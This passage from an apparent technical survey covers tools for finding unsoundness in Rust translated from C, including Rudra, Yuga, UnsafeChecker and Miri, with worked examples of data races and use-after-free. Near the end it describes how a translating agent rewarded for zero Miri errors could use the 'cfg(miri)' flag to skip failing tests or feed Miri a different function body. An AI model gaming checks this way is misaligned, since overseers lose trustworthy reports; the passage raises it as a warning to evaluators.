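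Of the 60 false alarms, 31 came from arithmetic on sizes and offsets that the analysis couldn't track exactly. Half of the 14 missed vulnerabilities involved library functions whose behaviour nobody had specified for the tool.

The second experiment is more convincing. UnsafeChecker ran over more than 100,000 published Rust libraries in two days, and the team inspected the results for about 10,000 of them. Removing duplicates left 1,736 warnings. People then used these warnings to write programs that made Miri report an error through safe public functions, which established 114 new bugs in 83 libraries. Maintainers or RustSec experts have confirmed 45 of them, and maintainers have fixed 27.

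Of the 114 bugs, 60 were out-of-bounds errors, 17 duplicated ownership and 11 were misaligned reads; 19 involved `ptr::read`. The total also includes five memory leaks, three integer overflows and a division by zero, which aren't UB in Rust, so somewhat fewer than 114 are soundness bugs. The team worked through about 15 warnings for each bug it confirmed. That ratio is a fair guide to the effort, but it doesn't measure precision, because nobody classified all the other warnings.

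All of these libraries came from the public registry, and Yin and colleagues didn't separately test Rust translated from C. Several of the exclusions would matter more there:

- Data races and false `Send` or `Sync` claims. The race between two calls to `set_program_name` is out of scope, and C programs keep a lot of state in global variables.
- The behaviour of foreign functions. A program that moves to Rust in stages goes on calling C for months.
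- Pointers that code turns into integers and back, as C programs often do. UnsafeChecker loses track of what such a pointer refers to.

UnsafeChecker's starting assumptions are a further problem for translated code. It assumes that arguments begin as live and valid, so it presumably treats a raw pointer passed to a safe function as valid. But the fault in the coreutils functions is that a safe caller can pass a pointer to freed memory. As described, UnsafeChecker might well miss this fault, so one would want to run Clippy's lint too.

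UnsafeChecker would probably miss `PathString` too. When `init` returns, the buffer is still alive, so no pointer to invalid memory escapes. The analysis of `slice` then starts afresh with a valid argument. Two of the missed vulnerabilities similarly depended on state outside a single call. UnsafeChecker is good at catching problems like the one in `hex_digit`, where nothing keeps the index below 16.

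### What a proof would add

A clean result from UnsafeChecker means that it found nothing. Proof tools can give a stronger answer. Kani, for instance, checks a function for all inputs of a given type at once:

```rust
#[kani::proof]
fn every_index() {
    hex_digit(kani::any());
}
```

`kani::any()` stands for every possible `usize`, so verification fails for the unsound version and succeeds once the bounds check is added. Someone has to write such a harness for each function, choose a concrete type for each generic function, and usually limit the number of loop iterations. A harness that calls `copy_struct::<u32>` would miss the same errors as the test.

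Verus requires more work from the programmer, who writes down what a function requires and guarantees, often with further statements about each loop. A solver then proves that the code complies. Yin and colleagues think Kani, Verus and similar tools are still difficult to apply to large programs full of raw pointers, which translated C programs generally are.

The specification also has to match the signature. If it requires `i < 16`, Verus can prove the unchecked `hex_digit` correct, but that proof protects only callers that Verus also checks. To show that a safe function is sound, the proof must succeed without such a requirement.

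## False Send and Sync claims, and the Rudra analyser

UnsafeChecker leaves data races out of its analysis. In Rust, a programmer can make a data race possible with a single line declaring that several threads may use a type at once. The line accesses no memory, and the compiler doesn't check whether the declaration is true.

### How the compiler derives the two markers

`Send` marks types whose values a program may move to another thread, and `Sync` marks types whose values several threads may hold ordinary `&` references to at the same time. The compiler automatically marks a structure `Send` if every field is `Send`, and `Sync` if every field is `Sync`. Data moved into a new thread must be `Send`, and a global variable declared with `static` must be `Sync`, even in a single-threaded program.

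Bae, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *RUDRA*, list the rules for some standard types, including these:

| Type | `Send` if | `Sync` if |
|---|---|---|
| `Vec<T>`, a growable array | `T` is `Send` | `T` is `Sync` |
| `RefCell<T>`, which can change its contents through a shared reference | `T` is `Send` | never |
| `Mutex<T>`, which puts its contents behind a lock | `T` is `Send` | `T` is `Send` |
| `Rc<T>`, a shared handle with a plain counter | never | never |
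| `Arc<T>`, a shared handle with an atomic counter | `T` is both | `T` is both |

A `Mutex` lets one thread at a time access its contents, so the contents only need to be safe to move between threads. `Rc` and `Arc` both count the handles to a value and free it when the last handle is dropped. `Arc` updates its counter atomically, so no other thread can change the count between the read and the write, but `Rc` uses ordinary addition.

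Raw pointers have neither marker, because the compiler can't tell what a pointer points to or what other code is using that data. A structure containing a raw pointer therefore loses both. This is often too cautious, since `Vec` itself is built on a raw pointer. A programmer can restore a marker by hand with `unsafe impl Sync for Name {}`, where the braces are empty because there is nothing to implement. According to Rust's guide to unsafe code, `unsafe` on such a line declares that the type upholds the trait's contract.

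The declaration covers every safe method of the type, including any added later. Bae and colleagues point out that a developer who doesn't know about the declaration can add a method that isn't thread-safe, making the type unsound without writing any unsafe code.

### A global pointer with safe methods

Suppose a C program counts events through a global pointer:

```c
static unsigned long total;
static unsigned long *hits = &total;

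void record(void) { *hits += 1; }
```

C2Rust would turn `hits` into a `static mut`, and every use of that needs an unsafe block. A translator under pressure to remove those blocks could write this instead:

```rust
static mut TOTAL: u64 = 0;

pub struct Counter(*mut u64);
unsafe impl Sync for Counter {}

impl Counter {
    pub fn add(&self, n: u64) { unsafe { *self.0 += n } }
    pub fn get(&self) -> u64 { unsafe { *self.0 } }
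}

pub static HITS: Counter = Counter(&raw mut TOTAL);
```

If the program uses the pointer in 40 places, the wrapper replaces 40 unsafe blocks with three uses of `unsafe`. A score that counts only unsafe blocks and unsafe functions omits the `unsafe impl` line. The field is private and always points to `TOTAL`, so callers can't supply a bad address, and the only error is the `Sync` claim.

Without that claim, the declaration of `HITS` fails to compile because a raw pointer isn't `Sync`, so the compiler error itself prompts programmers to add it. An answer in *How to convert this C code?*, a thread on Rust's user forum, explains this to someone converting C globals. It offers `unsafe impl Sync` as one possible fix, provided that threads can use the type simultaneously without extra precautions, a condition that someone copying the line can easily overlook.

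`Counter` doesn't meet it, as this witness proves:

```rust
fn main() {
    let t = std::thread::spawn(|| for _ in 0..1_000_000 { HITS.add(1) });
    for _ in 0..1_000_000 { HITS.add(1) }
    t.join().unwrap();
    println!("{}", HITS.get());
}
```

Each call to `add` reads the number, adds one and writes the result. If both threads read 41, both write 42 and the count misses one event. The program may print less than two million, but the data race is UB even if it prints exactly two million. If the pointer led to a linked list, two threads could free the same node.

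A single-threaded test always gets the right total from `add`, however many calls it makes, because a data race takes two threads. Google's *Mutable Static Variables* shows a counter in a `static mut` and calls the program sound because it has only one thread, although the compiler can't rely on that when it checks each function separately. In that program, every use of the counter has an unsafe block with a comment saying that no other thread exists. `Counter` removes those blocks, so a developer who later adds a thread won't see a comment saying that the code assumes there is only one.

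Running the test under Miri doesn't help either. Rust's own tests for Miri include a structure with a raw pointer and an `unsafe impl Sync`, used from one thread, and Miri is supposed to accept it. Even a test with several threads may miss a race, because the operating system chooses the order in which the threads run. *RustMC* (2025) describes a model checker that explores different orders systematically. The checker reported the conflicting writes in a program whose two threads changed one variable through raw pointers, but it relied on the program already having two threads.

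For a counter, an `AtomicU64` is both sound and the shortest option. It supports the same operations from any number of threads and needs no `unsafe`. For more complex values, Rust's advice on replacing `static mut` is to use a lock. An author who needs a shareable raw pointer can still warn callers by making its constructor an unsafe function. c-scape, a handwritten Rust implementation of the lower half of C's standard library, does this for a pointer type with the same `unsafe impl Sync`, and the documentation requires the pointer to be safe to share.

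### What published translators do with globals

A short search of published machine translations found no false `Send` or `Sync` claim. The search didn't cover the translators' code repositories, so it is weak evidence that none exist.

The papers mostly describe sound replacements for C globals. *RustMap* (2025) puts them behind a `Mutex` and initialises them on first use. In *Translating C To Rust* (2024), a study of people translating by hand, one participant used a lock for the global list of files in `csplit` and another used an atomic integer. *From C to Idiomatic Rust* (2026) describes an agentic port of the client for iodine, a network tunnelling tool, that turned 13 globals into atomics and put three behind locks.

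That port also shows why a translator might prefer the false claim. *From C to Idiomatic Rust* warns that patterns causing deadlocks, in which code waits forever for a lock, compile, pass static checks and fail only under real traffic. A `Counter` never waits for anything and behaves exactly like the C code. A careless attempt at the sound version could therefore fail a test suite that the unsound version passes.

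A lock on the Rust side cannot protect some globals. The C function `getopt`, which parses command-line options, returns part of its result in global variables, and the C library writes to them without taking any Rust lock. *From C to Idiomatic Rust* offers only one sound solution, which is to replace `getopt` with a Rust parser.

The closest thing to a candidate is in *EvoC2Rust* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025). Its translator gives the model a library of ready-made types, including `Ptr<T>`, which imitates a C pointer, and `Global<T>`, which wraps a global in a `Mutex` so that the code needs no unsafe blocks. By the rules in the table, a `Mutex` around a `Ptr<T>` is `Sync` only if `Ptr<T>` is `Send`. If `Ptr<T>` contains a raw pointer, someone must have claimed a marker by hand, and the lock would protect the pointer but not the memory it points to, which any copy of the pointer can reach.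 The paper does not show such a claim, so confirming it would require reading the library's code.

Wang and colleagues' results can't show whether the library types are sound. Their benchmarks are single-threaded, so they wouldn't expose data races caused by false Send or Sync claims. They also report that about 97% to 98% of the translated code is free of unsafe functions and blocks, and that the share rises slightly in larger projects because the library's unsafe blocks stay roughly fixed while the project grows. These percentages would be the same whether or not the library types were sound.

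### MappedMutexGuard

The best-documented false claim is in handwritten code, in `futures`, Rust's official library for asynchronous programming. Locking a `Mutex<T>` in this library returns a guard, which gives access to the `T` and releases the lock when it goes away. Its `map` method narrows the access, for example to one field. The caller supplies a function from `&mut T` to `&mut U`, and `map` returns a new guard, simplified here:

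```rust
pub struct MappedMutexGuard<'a, T, U> {
    mutex: &'a Mutex<T>,
    value: *mut U,
}
unsafe impl<T: Send, U> Send for MappedMutexGuard<'_, T, U> {}
unsafe impl<T: Sync, U> Sync for MappedMutexGuard<'_, T, U> {}
```

The guard's raw pointer prevents the compiler from implementing `Send` and `Sync` automatically, so the guard's developers implemented them by hand. They required `T` to be thread-safe but put no condition on `U`, the type that users can access through the guard.

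If `U` is a field of `T`, the condition on `T` usually covers it. The supplied function doesn't have to return a part of `T`, however. Bae and colleagues give one that ignores its argument and returns a newly allocated `Rc`. Built into a complete program, it looks like this:

```rust
fn main() {
    let mutex = Mutex::new(());
    let guard = block_on(mutex.lock());
    let mapped = MutexGuard::map(guard, |_| Box::leak(Box::new(Rc::new(true))));
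    std::thread::scope(|s| {
        s.spawn(|| { let _a = Rc::clone(&*mapped); });
        s.spawn(|| { let _b = Rc::clone(&*mapped); });
    });
    println!("{}", **mapped);
}
```

The counter in the `Rc` starts at 1. If both threads clone the `Rc` at the same moment, both read 1 and write 2, although there are now three handles. When the threads end, they drop their clones and the counter falls to 0. `Rc` then frees the value, and the last line reads freed memory.

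The repair adds `U: Send` to one claim and `U: Sync` to the other. `Rc` is neither `Send` nor `Sync`, so the compiler then rejects the program. The bug had been in the code for about a year. Bae and colleagues note that `map` and the two claims aren't next to each other in the source, which makes the mismatch hard to notice in review.

### The three patterns behind Rudra

Bae and colleagues found this bug with Rudra, a static analyser they built to scan every library in Rust's public registry. UnsafeChecker scans the registry in the same way. Rudra searches for three patterns that the team had found repeatedly in known vulnerabilities.

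A panic-safety bug occurs when a panic interrupts unsafe code that has left a value half-changed. Rust normally responds to a panic by running the clean-up code of every function in progress, and that code or a later user may then receive the half-changed value. The standard library's `String::retain`, which keeps the characters that a caller-supplied function approves, had this bug. For example, UTF-8 stores the string `0è0` as `30 C3 A8 30`. If the function rejects the first character and accepts the second, `retain` moves `C3 A8` one byte to the left. If the function then panics, the string is left as `C3 A8 A8 30`. The stray `A8` makes it invalid UTF-8, but other string code relies on strings being valid. The fix sets the string's length to zero during the loop.

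**Higher-order invariants.** A safe function may not assume that code supplied by its caller behaves sensibly. The standard library's `join`, which concatenates strings with a separator, read each element's text twice, first to compute the total length and then to copy it. If three elements joined with `-` each gave `123456` on the first read and `0` on the second, `join` reserved 20 bytes, wrote only five, and returned all 20, including 15 uninitialised bytes.

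One algorithm looks for both patterns. It marks the places where unsafe code bypasses the ownership rules, for example by duplicating a value with `ptr::read` or leaving memory uninitialised. It then checks whether the affected data can flow to a call that the compiler can't resolve without knowing a generic type. The generic function's caller supplies the code for such a call, and that code may panic or return any value.

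**Send/Sync variance.** This is the pattern of `MappedMutexGuard`, where a generic type claims a marker under the wrong conditions on its type parameters. Rudra doesn't analyse the method bodies. It estimates the necessary conditions from the signatures:

```text
for each handwritten Send or Sync claim on a type:
    for each type parameter T not inside PhantomData:
        if the claim is Send:
            needed = {Send}
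        if the claim is Sync:
            needed = {}
            for each safe method that takes &self:
                if it takes or returns a T by value:  add Send
                if it returns a &T:                   add Sync
        if the claim does not require everything in needed of T:
            report the claim
```

Moving a container to another thread moves the `T` inside it, so a `Send` claim always needs `T: Send`. The bounds for a `Sync` claim depend on what a thread can do with a shared reference to the container. If a method returns a `T` by value, one thread can take a `T` that another thread put in, so the claim needs `T: Send`. If a method returns `&T`, two threads can access the same `T` at once, so the claim needs `T: Sync`. If no method does either, the signatures don't imply any bound on `T`.

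`MappedMutexGuard` has a method that returns `&U`, so its `Sync` claim needs `U: Sync`, and its `Send` claim needs `U: Send`. The original code required neither bound.

Because Rudra checks only signatures, it reports false positives for types that enforce thread safety at run time. The `fragile` library marks its wrapper types as `Send` and `Sync` for any `T`, but their methods first check that the current thread created the value, and panic if it didn't.

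### Scanning 43,000 packages

In the main experiment, Bae and colleagues ran Rudra on all 43,000 packages in the registry as of July 2020. It could analyse about 33,000; most of the others no longer compiled. The scan took 6.5 hours on one 32-core machine. An average package took over half a minute to compile, including 18 milliseconds for Rudra's own analysis.

The team reported 264 previously unknown memory-safety bugs in 145 packages. These led to 76 entries in the CVE catalogue of vulnerabilities and 112 RustSec advisories, just over half of the memory-safety bugs that RustSec had recorded since 2016. `Send`/`Sync` bugs accounted for 142 of the 264, including one in the Rust compiler. Independent reviewers reproduced the paper's results, according to sysartifacts' *Artifact Review Summary*.

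Users can choose between three precision settings. The table counts every report that the team judged a true bug:

| Setting | Panic and higher-order reports | True | Send/Sync reports | True |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 137 | 73 (53.3%) | 367 | 178 (48.5%) |
| Medium | 434 | 136 (31.3%) | 793 | 279 (35.2%) |
| Low | 1,214 | 194 (16.0%) | 1,176 | 308 (26.2%) |

Changing Rudra's precision setting from high to low adds 809 `Send`/`Sync` reports and 130 true bugs, so about one in six of the extra reports is a true bug. The extra reports are practical to review, since the team reviewed about 150 an hour and dismissed most false alarms in seconds. For comparison, the registry contained 330,000 functions with unsafe code behind a safe signature.

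Six of the affected packages came with fuzzers, programs that test code with random inputs. After 24 hours, the fuzzers had found none of the eight bugs Rudra had found in those packages. Some never called the faulty functions, and others called them with only one type, which didn't trigger the bug.

### Running Rudra today, and on translated code

Rudra relies on the Rust compiler's internals, which change constantly. According to its README, Rudra's main version uses a compiler build from 21 October 2021. Yin and colleagues were still able to use Rudra in their 2026 comparison, but that compiler predates the 2024 edition of Rust and can't build a translation written for that edition.

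No single tool has replaced Rudra. Clippy includes two checks derived from it, one for vectors with uninitialised contents and one for part of the rule for `Send` claims. In *CULPA*, Chen, Lu and colleagues criticise earlier analysers as fragmented because each targets particular patterns, and they start from the causes of unsafety instead. Language-model agents can also look for false thread-safety claims. In *Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings*, Momeu and Sen (2026) list such claims among nine hazards, and the bugs their agents found include a data race in `mlua`, a handwritten Rust interface to the Lua language.

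An updated Rudra would still miss most of the wrappers that translators are likely to write, because its patterns depend on generic types. The unchecked `hex_digit` and `dot_or_dotdot`, which is no longer marked `unsafe`, have no type parameters and call no code supplied by their callers, so neither matches a pattern. At the low setting, Rudra treats turning a pointer into a reference as a bypass, but it reports one only if the result reaches an unresolvable call. `PathString` has no such call, and the one in `copy_struct` fills the buffer before `ptr::read` duplicates anything.

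Rudra would probably miss `Counter` too, although it makes the kind of claim that Rudra examines, because the published algorithm loops over type parameters and `Counter` has none. A generic `Shared<T>` with an unconditional `Sync` claim and a method returning `&T` would trigger a report. If the translator then added the bound `T: Sync`, the report would go away, but a method that changes the value without a lock would still cause a data race.

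Rudra would be most useful where a translator turns C's `void *` code into generic Rust. A sort might copy an element out with `ptr::read`, call the caller's comparison function and then write the element back. If the comparison panics, two copies remain and Rust frees both. C has no panics, so a faithful translation can introduce this fault. Rudra should catch it if the comparison is a generic parameter, but the published algorithm doesn't consider calls through a plain function pointer, which is the more literal translation of the C.

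Bae and colleagues' own test of Rudra on four operating-system kernels written in Rust supports this. Rudra produced only 16 reports for about 87,000 lines, which they explain by saying that kernels use few generic types. Two of the reports were real bugs. In both, a safe function treated any address it received as a block of memory to free.

### Yuga and wrong lifetime annotations

Lifetime errors need a different analysis. Nitin, Mulhern and colleagues (2023), in *YUGA*, describe an analyser for functions whose signatures tie a result to the wrong argument. Their example has roughly this signature:

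```rust
fn bar<'a, 'b>(x: &'a String, y: &'b String) -> Foo<'a>
```

`Foo` holds a raw pointer, and `bar` sets it to the address of `y`. The signature ties the result's lifetime to `x`, so the compiler lets a caller free `y` and keep the result. If `Foo` held an ordinary reference, the compiler would detect the mismatch, but raw pointers have no lifetimes.

Yuga first applies the lifetime annotations in a function's signature to the references, pointers and fields inside each argument and result. It then finds pairs of these with incompatible lifetimes and traces data through the function body to check whether a value passes from one to the other. Finally, simple filters remove common false alarms.

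On a set of known vulnerabilities, 87.5% of Yuga's reports were correct, and none of the other static analysers that Nitin and colleagues tried found any of these bugs. Yuga produced 85 reports on 372 Rust libraries. Three were exploitable vulnerabilities, and the team classed the rest as weaknesses that could become vulnerabilities as the code changes. That second group would include an unsound signature whose callers all use it safely, so Yuga is more useful to a maintainer of translated code than the low number of exploitable bugs suggests.

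Yuga probably wouldn't have caught `PathString`, though, because it compares annotations and the original type had no lifetime parameter to compare with that of the bytes. It would be more useful during the repair, when the type has become `PathString<'a>` and an agent working through hundreds of compiler errors might attach `'a` to the wrong buffer.

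## Running translated code under Miri

Miri runs the code and stops at the first undefined behaviour it detects, whereas Clippy, UnsafeChecker, Rudra and Yuga analyse code without running it. It comes with Rust's nightly toolchain, the preview version of the compiler, and the command `cargo miri test` runs a project's existing tests under it. For a translator that already has tests in Rust, this is about the easiest check to run, though how much it finds depends almost entirely on what the tests do.

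### What Miri keeps track of

A normal build turns MIR into machine code, in which a pointer is only a number and freed memory looks like any other memory. *Miri: Practical Undefined Behavior Detection for Rust* (Jung, Kimock and colleagues, 2026) explains that Miri instead executes the MIR one statement at a time. This lets it keep records that machine code lacks. Miri gives each block of memory an identity number and records its address, size and alignment. It also records whether the program has stored anything in each byte. Each pointer carries the number of the block it came from, which is called its provenance.

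In outline, a read or write through a pointer has to pass six checks:

1. The pointer's block still exists.
2. Every byte of the access lies inside that block.
3. The address is a multiple of the type's alignment.
4. For a read, the bytes hold stored data and form a permitted value of the type.
5. No other thread has made a conflicting access without synchronisation.
6. The aliasing rules still allow access through this pointer.

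`hex_digit(16)` fails the second check because the table's block ends after byte 15, though Miri may stop earlier, at the assumption about the index inside `get_unchecked`. Provenance matters when the index is larger. The address for `hex_digit(4096)` might fall inside another live table, and a processor would read it without faulting. Miri still reports an error because the pointer came from `HEX`.

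Errors of the fourth kind can make a program behave in ways that look impossible. Jung and colleagues give a program that takes an 8-bit integer from uninitialised memory, wrongly declares to the compiler that it is initialised, and asserts that it is negative, zero or positive. When the program is built with optimisations under Rust 1.88, the assertion fails and the program stops. Miri instead reports the false declaration.

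Miri detects data races by keeping a clock for each thread, which records the latest event in every other thread that synchronization guarantees has already happened. When a thread takes a lock, Miri updates that thread's clock with the events recorded in the clock of the thread that released the lock. Miri also records which thread last wrote each byte and when. If a thread reads a byte and its clock doesn't cover the last write, Miri reports a race, even if the write happened long before the read in that run.

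Jung and colleagues call Miri the first tool that can find all de facto undefined behaviour (UB) in deterministic Rust programs. De facto UB is behaviour that violates the assumptions of today's compiler; a later compiler may assume more. Deterministic programs are those whose behaviour doesn't depend on thread timing or on where memory blocks are placed. Miri chooses both at random, starting from a fixed seed, and tries one possibility per run.

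### Stacked Borrows and Tree Borrows

The sixth check concerns aliasing, where several pointers lead to the same memory. Rust has no settled rule for exactly when unsafe code breaks the compiler's assumption that a mutable reference has exclusive access. Miri implements two proposals, both labeled experimental in its documentation.

Stacked Borrows, the default, keeps a stack for each memory location, listing the pointers that may use it. A newly derived pointer goes on top. Writing through an older pointer, or making a new mutable reference from it, removes whatever lies above it. An example adapted from Jung (2025), in *What's "new" in Miri (and also, there's a Miri paper!)*, goes wrong in the last line:

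```rust
let mut n = 42;
let target = &mut n;
let raw = target as *mut i32;
drop(&mut *target);      // makes a new reference, then discards it
unsafe { *raw = 13 };    // UB under Stacked Borrows
```

`raw` starts on the stack above `target`. The fourth line makes a mutable reference from `target`, which removes `raw` from the stack, so the write through `raw` is no longer allowed. Miri reports the line that created the pointer and the line that invalidated it.

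Tree Borrows arranges pointers in a tree according to which came from which, and lets a new mutable reference wait until its first write before it claims exclusive use. This example turns one raw pointer into two mutable references, as a translator might when a C function receives the same address twice:

```rust
let mut n = 0;
let p = &raw mut n;
let a = unsafe { &mut *p };
let b = unsafe { &mut *p };
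*b = 2;
*a = 1;                  // UB under both models
```

The write through `b` disables `a` because the two are separate branches of the tree. Without the line `*b = 2`, Tree Borrows accepts the program, but Stacked Borrows still rejects it because creating `b` is enough to invalidate `a`.

Code that passes under Tree Borrows, the more lenient model, may count as UB later, because the final rules will probably be stricter, according to Rust's documentation for Miri. Momeu and Sen treat aliasing violations as UB but list them separately because, they say, these violations don't corrupt memory with current compilers. That may be true of corruption in the narrow sense, but aliasing violations did cause the compiler to miscompile parts of Bun's port.

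### What a silent run is worth

The Rust documentation states that Miri "fundamentally cannot ensure that your code is *sound*". A report of UB from a witness is conclusive, but a run without one applies only to the calls that the program made, in the order and on the threads of that run.

While testing Yuga, Nitin and colleagues ran Miri on code with 27 artificial bugs in lifetime annotations, each with a function that exploited it. Miri reported all 27 bugs when it ran the exploits and none without them.

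Ordinary tests sometimes trigger reports. Jung and colleagues ran the test suites of the 100,778 most downloaded Rust libraries under Miri, which took 11 days. After they removed libraries that didn't build or had no tests, 59,136 remained, and Miri found UB in 4,595 of them (7.8%). About 70% of the individual tests passed. The UB count presumably includes violations of Stacked Borrows, which Miri checks by default.

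Miri found a bug in `rand`, the usual Rust library for random numbers. The library read from misaligned addresses on x86 processors, and a comment explained that x86 allows this, but Rust forbids such reads on every processor. A translator could easily make the same mistake, since the C version of such a read works on the same machine.

Those tests came from people who wrote Rust and often knew where the unsafe code was. Tests carried over from C can be narrow even for ordinary behaviour. In *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C*, Hassnain (2026) re-tested eleven translators on newly generated inputs. The translators' own checks had accepted 86 defective translations, and for 81 of them the published check had never compared the C and Rust programs on an input that exposes the defect. Miri checks only the executions its inputs produce, so running it on those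 same checks would leave the same gaps. Hassnain's new inputs wouldn't necessarily help with soundness either, because he counts a difference only where the C program has no UB.

A benchmark can also leave out revealing inputs on purpose. *TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators* (Okhravi, Ogden and colleagues, 2026) describes the tests for a translation programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The benchmark's automated scoring skips every test known to cause UB in the C program, which removes the tests closest to a witness.

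### The four forms under Miri

| Form | Example | Would the program's own tests trigger a report? | Caller that would |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked indexing | `hex_digit` | No | Passes index 16 |
| Lifetime extension | `PathString` | No, if all callers keep their buffers | Drops the buffer, then calls `slice` |
| Byte reinterpretation | `copy_struct` | Possibly, for alignment only | Asks for a `String` |
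| False `Send` or `Sync` claim | `Counter` | Not from a single thread | Calls `add` on a second thread |

With `PathString`, Miri stops inside `slice` when the function builds a reference to freed memory. The error message also shows where the program allocated and freed the buffer, but not `init`, where the code lost the lifetime. An agent that repairs the code shown in the message might keep the buffer alive in that one caller and leave the type unsound.

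`copy_struct` is the only case where an existing test may be enough. Unlike ordinary allocators, Miri respects only the alignment that the program requested, which is 1 for this buffer, so even the test that reads a `u32` can fail. If every such address were equally likely, the `u32` would be misaligned in three runs out of four, and Miri would report an error. The option `-Zmiri-symbolic-alignment-check` makes detection independent of the actual address by checking the requested alignment instead, but it produces some false alarms.

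Changing the read to `read_unaligned` stops Miri from reporting an error in the `u32` test, and only a caller that requests a type such as `String` or `bool` can still trigger a report. The real library reads another process's memory through a system call that Miri may not implement, in which case the test needs a stand-in for `read`.

One call to `add` on each of two threads is enough for Miri to detect the race in `Counter`, whereas the earlier witness needed a million additions per thread, because Miri checks for missing synchronisation rather than a wrong total. In a similar program with one write and one read, Miri found the race in about 90% of runs. The option `-Zmiri-many-seeds` runs a program with 64 different seeds, so Miri is almost certain to detect a race this common at least once.

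Two Rust tests that both use the global `HITS` can also race with each other. `cargo miri test` can detect this race, but the test runner nextest can't, because it runs each test in a separate process. Those separate processes are the way to get a result for every test, though, since Miri aborts at the first error. A translation full of globals is worth running under both.

Finding rarer races requires a more systematic search. Jung describes an experimental link between Miri and GenMC, a tool that enumerates all behaviours of a concurrent program if it has no unbounded loops. When he wrote, the link was slow and required a custom build of Miri. It would still need a test that starts a second thread.

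### Why translated C often won't run

`cargo miri test` doesn't run the shell scripts that test coreutils. A script could start each program with `cargo miri run` instead, but the program could then call only the foreign functions that Miri provides.

Miri needs MIR for everything it executes, and a compiled C library has none. Miri therefore replaces common external functions with its own versions, which make up more than a third of its source code. These cover basic file access, environment variables, threads, clocks, pipes, many Intel vector instructions, and C functions such as `malloc`, `free` and `exit`. Linux has the best support. If a program calls any other external function, Miri stops with the message "unsupported operation". This happened in 21.7% of the libraries that Jung and colleagues tested. Code derived from C2Rust tends to depend on the C library more than handwritten Rust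 does.

Miri doesn't support networking. It could test parts of the Rust port of iodine, the network tunnelling client, but not the code that exchanges packets.

Miri is also harder to use on a project that moves to Rust in stages, because part of the code is still C. The experimental option `-Zmiri-native-lib` lets Miri call a compiled C library on Unix systems. Arguments and results can only be integers and pointers. Rust code can't access memory that the C library allocated, which rules out the common C pattern in which a function creates a structure and returns its address. Miri also stops tracking initialisation and provenance for memory that it shares with the C code, so it can miss UB there. On Linux, another option under development traces which memory the C code accesses.

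C programs that store pointers as integers run into a milder restriction. When a program converts an integer back to a pointer, Miri can't determine which block the pointer belongs to. It therefore accepts an access to any live block whose address the program has already converted to an integer, and warns that it may miss bugs.

Miri is also slow. In a small benchmark that fills an array and adds one to each element, Jung and colleagues measured it at 3,000 to 7,000 times slower than an unoptimised native build. At that rate, one second of native work takes between 50 minutes and two hours. Developers usually reduce the number of iterations in long tests, which is reasonable but can remove the iteration that would have reached an unusual state.

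### AddressSanitizer in Miri's place

When Miri can't run a program, the usual substitute is AddressSanitizer, a compiler option that adds checks to the machine code. It keeps a map of which memory the program may use, puts forbidden zones around blocks, and delays reusing freed blocks so that late accesses hit forbidden memory. It slows programs by less than a factor of ten, according to Jung and colleagues. Programs can still call the operating system and C libraries, and if the C code is compiled with the same option, the checks cover both languages.

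AddressSanitizer needs the same extra callers as Miri and detects fewer errors with them. Index 16 normally lands in the redzone after the table, but a larger index can skip the redzone and land in another live object, in which case AddressSanitizer does not report the error. It would normally detect the read through `PathString` after the buffer is gone, but only when the program reads the bytes, not when it creates the reference. It reports the double free of a `String`, but not a `bool` with the value 2. Detecting the race in `Counter` requires ThreadSanitizer, which needs a separate build.

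A sanitizer also checks the program at a late stage. By then, the Rust compiler may have optimised the code on the assumption that it has no UB, and some information about types and references is gone. A program can therefore contain UB in its source, pass every sanitizer today, and break after a compiler update.

Several research tools try to extend Miri's precise checking to foreign code. *A Study of Undefined Behavior Across Foreign Function Boundaries in Rust Libraries* (2024) combined Miri with an interpreter for LLVM's intermediate code, which compilers can also produce from C. It ran libraries that call foreign functions and found 46 instances of undefined or undesired behaviour in 37 of them. Many were aliasing violations, and Tree Borrows was much more permissive about these than Stacked Borrows.

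Other tools check compiled code instead of interpreting it as Miri does. *Securing Mixed Rust with Hardware Capabilities* (2025) describes CapsLock, a hardware design for tracking pointers. CapsLock ran 10,478 library tests that Miri had rejected as unsupported, and found eight previously unknown violations of Rust's rules across the language boundary. BorrowSanitizer, from the researchers behind *A Mixed-Methods Study on the Implications of Unsafe Rust* (2024), compiles the checks for Tree Borrows into the program. According to Momeu and Sen, it also covers accesses from C code linked into the same program. Either approach could suit half-translated programs better than Miri does, but both still need a caller that triggers the wrapper's unsound behavior.

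### A translator that ran Miri

In *SafeTrans*, Farrukh, Coskun and colleagues (2026) had six language models translate 2,653 C programs into Rust and repeatedly repair the translations. For the best model, GPT-4o, repair raised the share of successful translations from 54% to 80%. They then ran the analysers Miri, Rudra and RAPx. According to an earlier version of *SafeTrans* (2025), none of the three reported anything.

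Miri's results are less reassuring than they sound because only 0.89% to 4.4% of the translations, depending on the model, contained unsafe blocks, so there was very little for Miri to find in most of them. One translation that did contain unsafe code was a B+ tree translated by GPT-4o. A loop copied from C became a Rust range that was empty in some cases, so the loop did nothing and the program then crashed on a null pointer. Miri normally reports a null dereference as soon as it executes one, so its run presumably never reached that point.

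Miri was a final check here, and the models did not receive its output as feedback. A short search found no other published translator that runs Miri on its output, which is weak evidence that none does. The Miri runs on Bun began only after the translation.

Miri's reports should be useful to a translating agent because they identify the failing line and often the earlier lines that led to it. But an agent rewarded for producing no Miri errors can easily avoid them without fixing the code. Miri sets a flag, `cfg(miri)`, that code can check at compile time. Developers use it legitimately to skip tests that Miri can't run, but an agent could use it to skip a failing test or to give Miri a different function body. Anyone who counts Miri results should search for that flag and report skipped tests separately from passed ones.

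### Programs that generate callers

Since the missing piece is a caller, one can have a program write callers automatically. The safe signatures of a library provide most of the necessary information. For `PathString`, a generator might start with these:

```text
make a buffer        nothing      -> Vec<u8>
PathString::init     &[u8]        -> PathString
PathString::slice    &PathString  -> &[u8]
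drop                 Vec<u8>      -> nothing
```

The test generator keeps a list of the values it has, picks a function whose arguments it can supply, calls it, and adds the result to the list. One short sequence it can generate makes a buffer, calls `init`, drops the buffer, and then calls `slice`. This sequence compiles, and Miri reports the use of freed memory.

False alarms are not much of a problem, because any generated program that uses only safe functions and makes Miri report undefined behavior demonstrates unsoundness. SyRust and Crabtree work along these lines, and Jung and colleagues report that both have found new bugs in Rust libraries. Crabtree also uses code coverage to decide which calls to try next.

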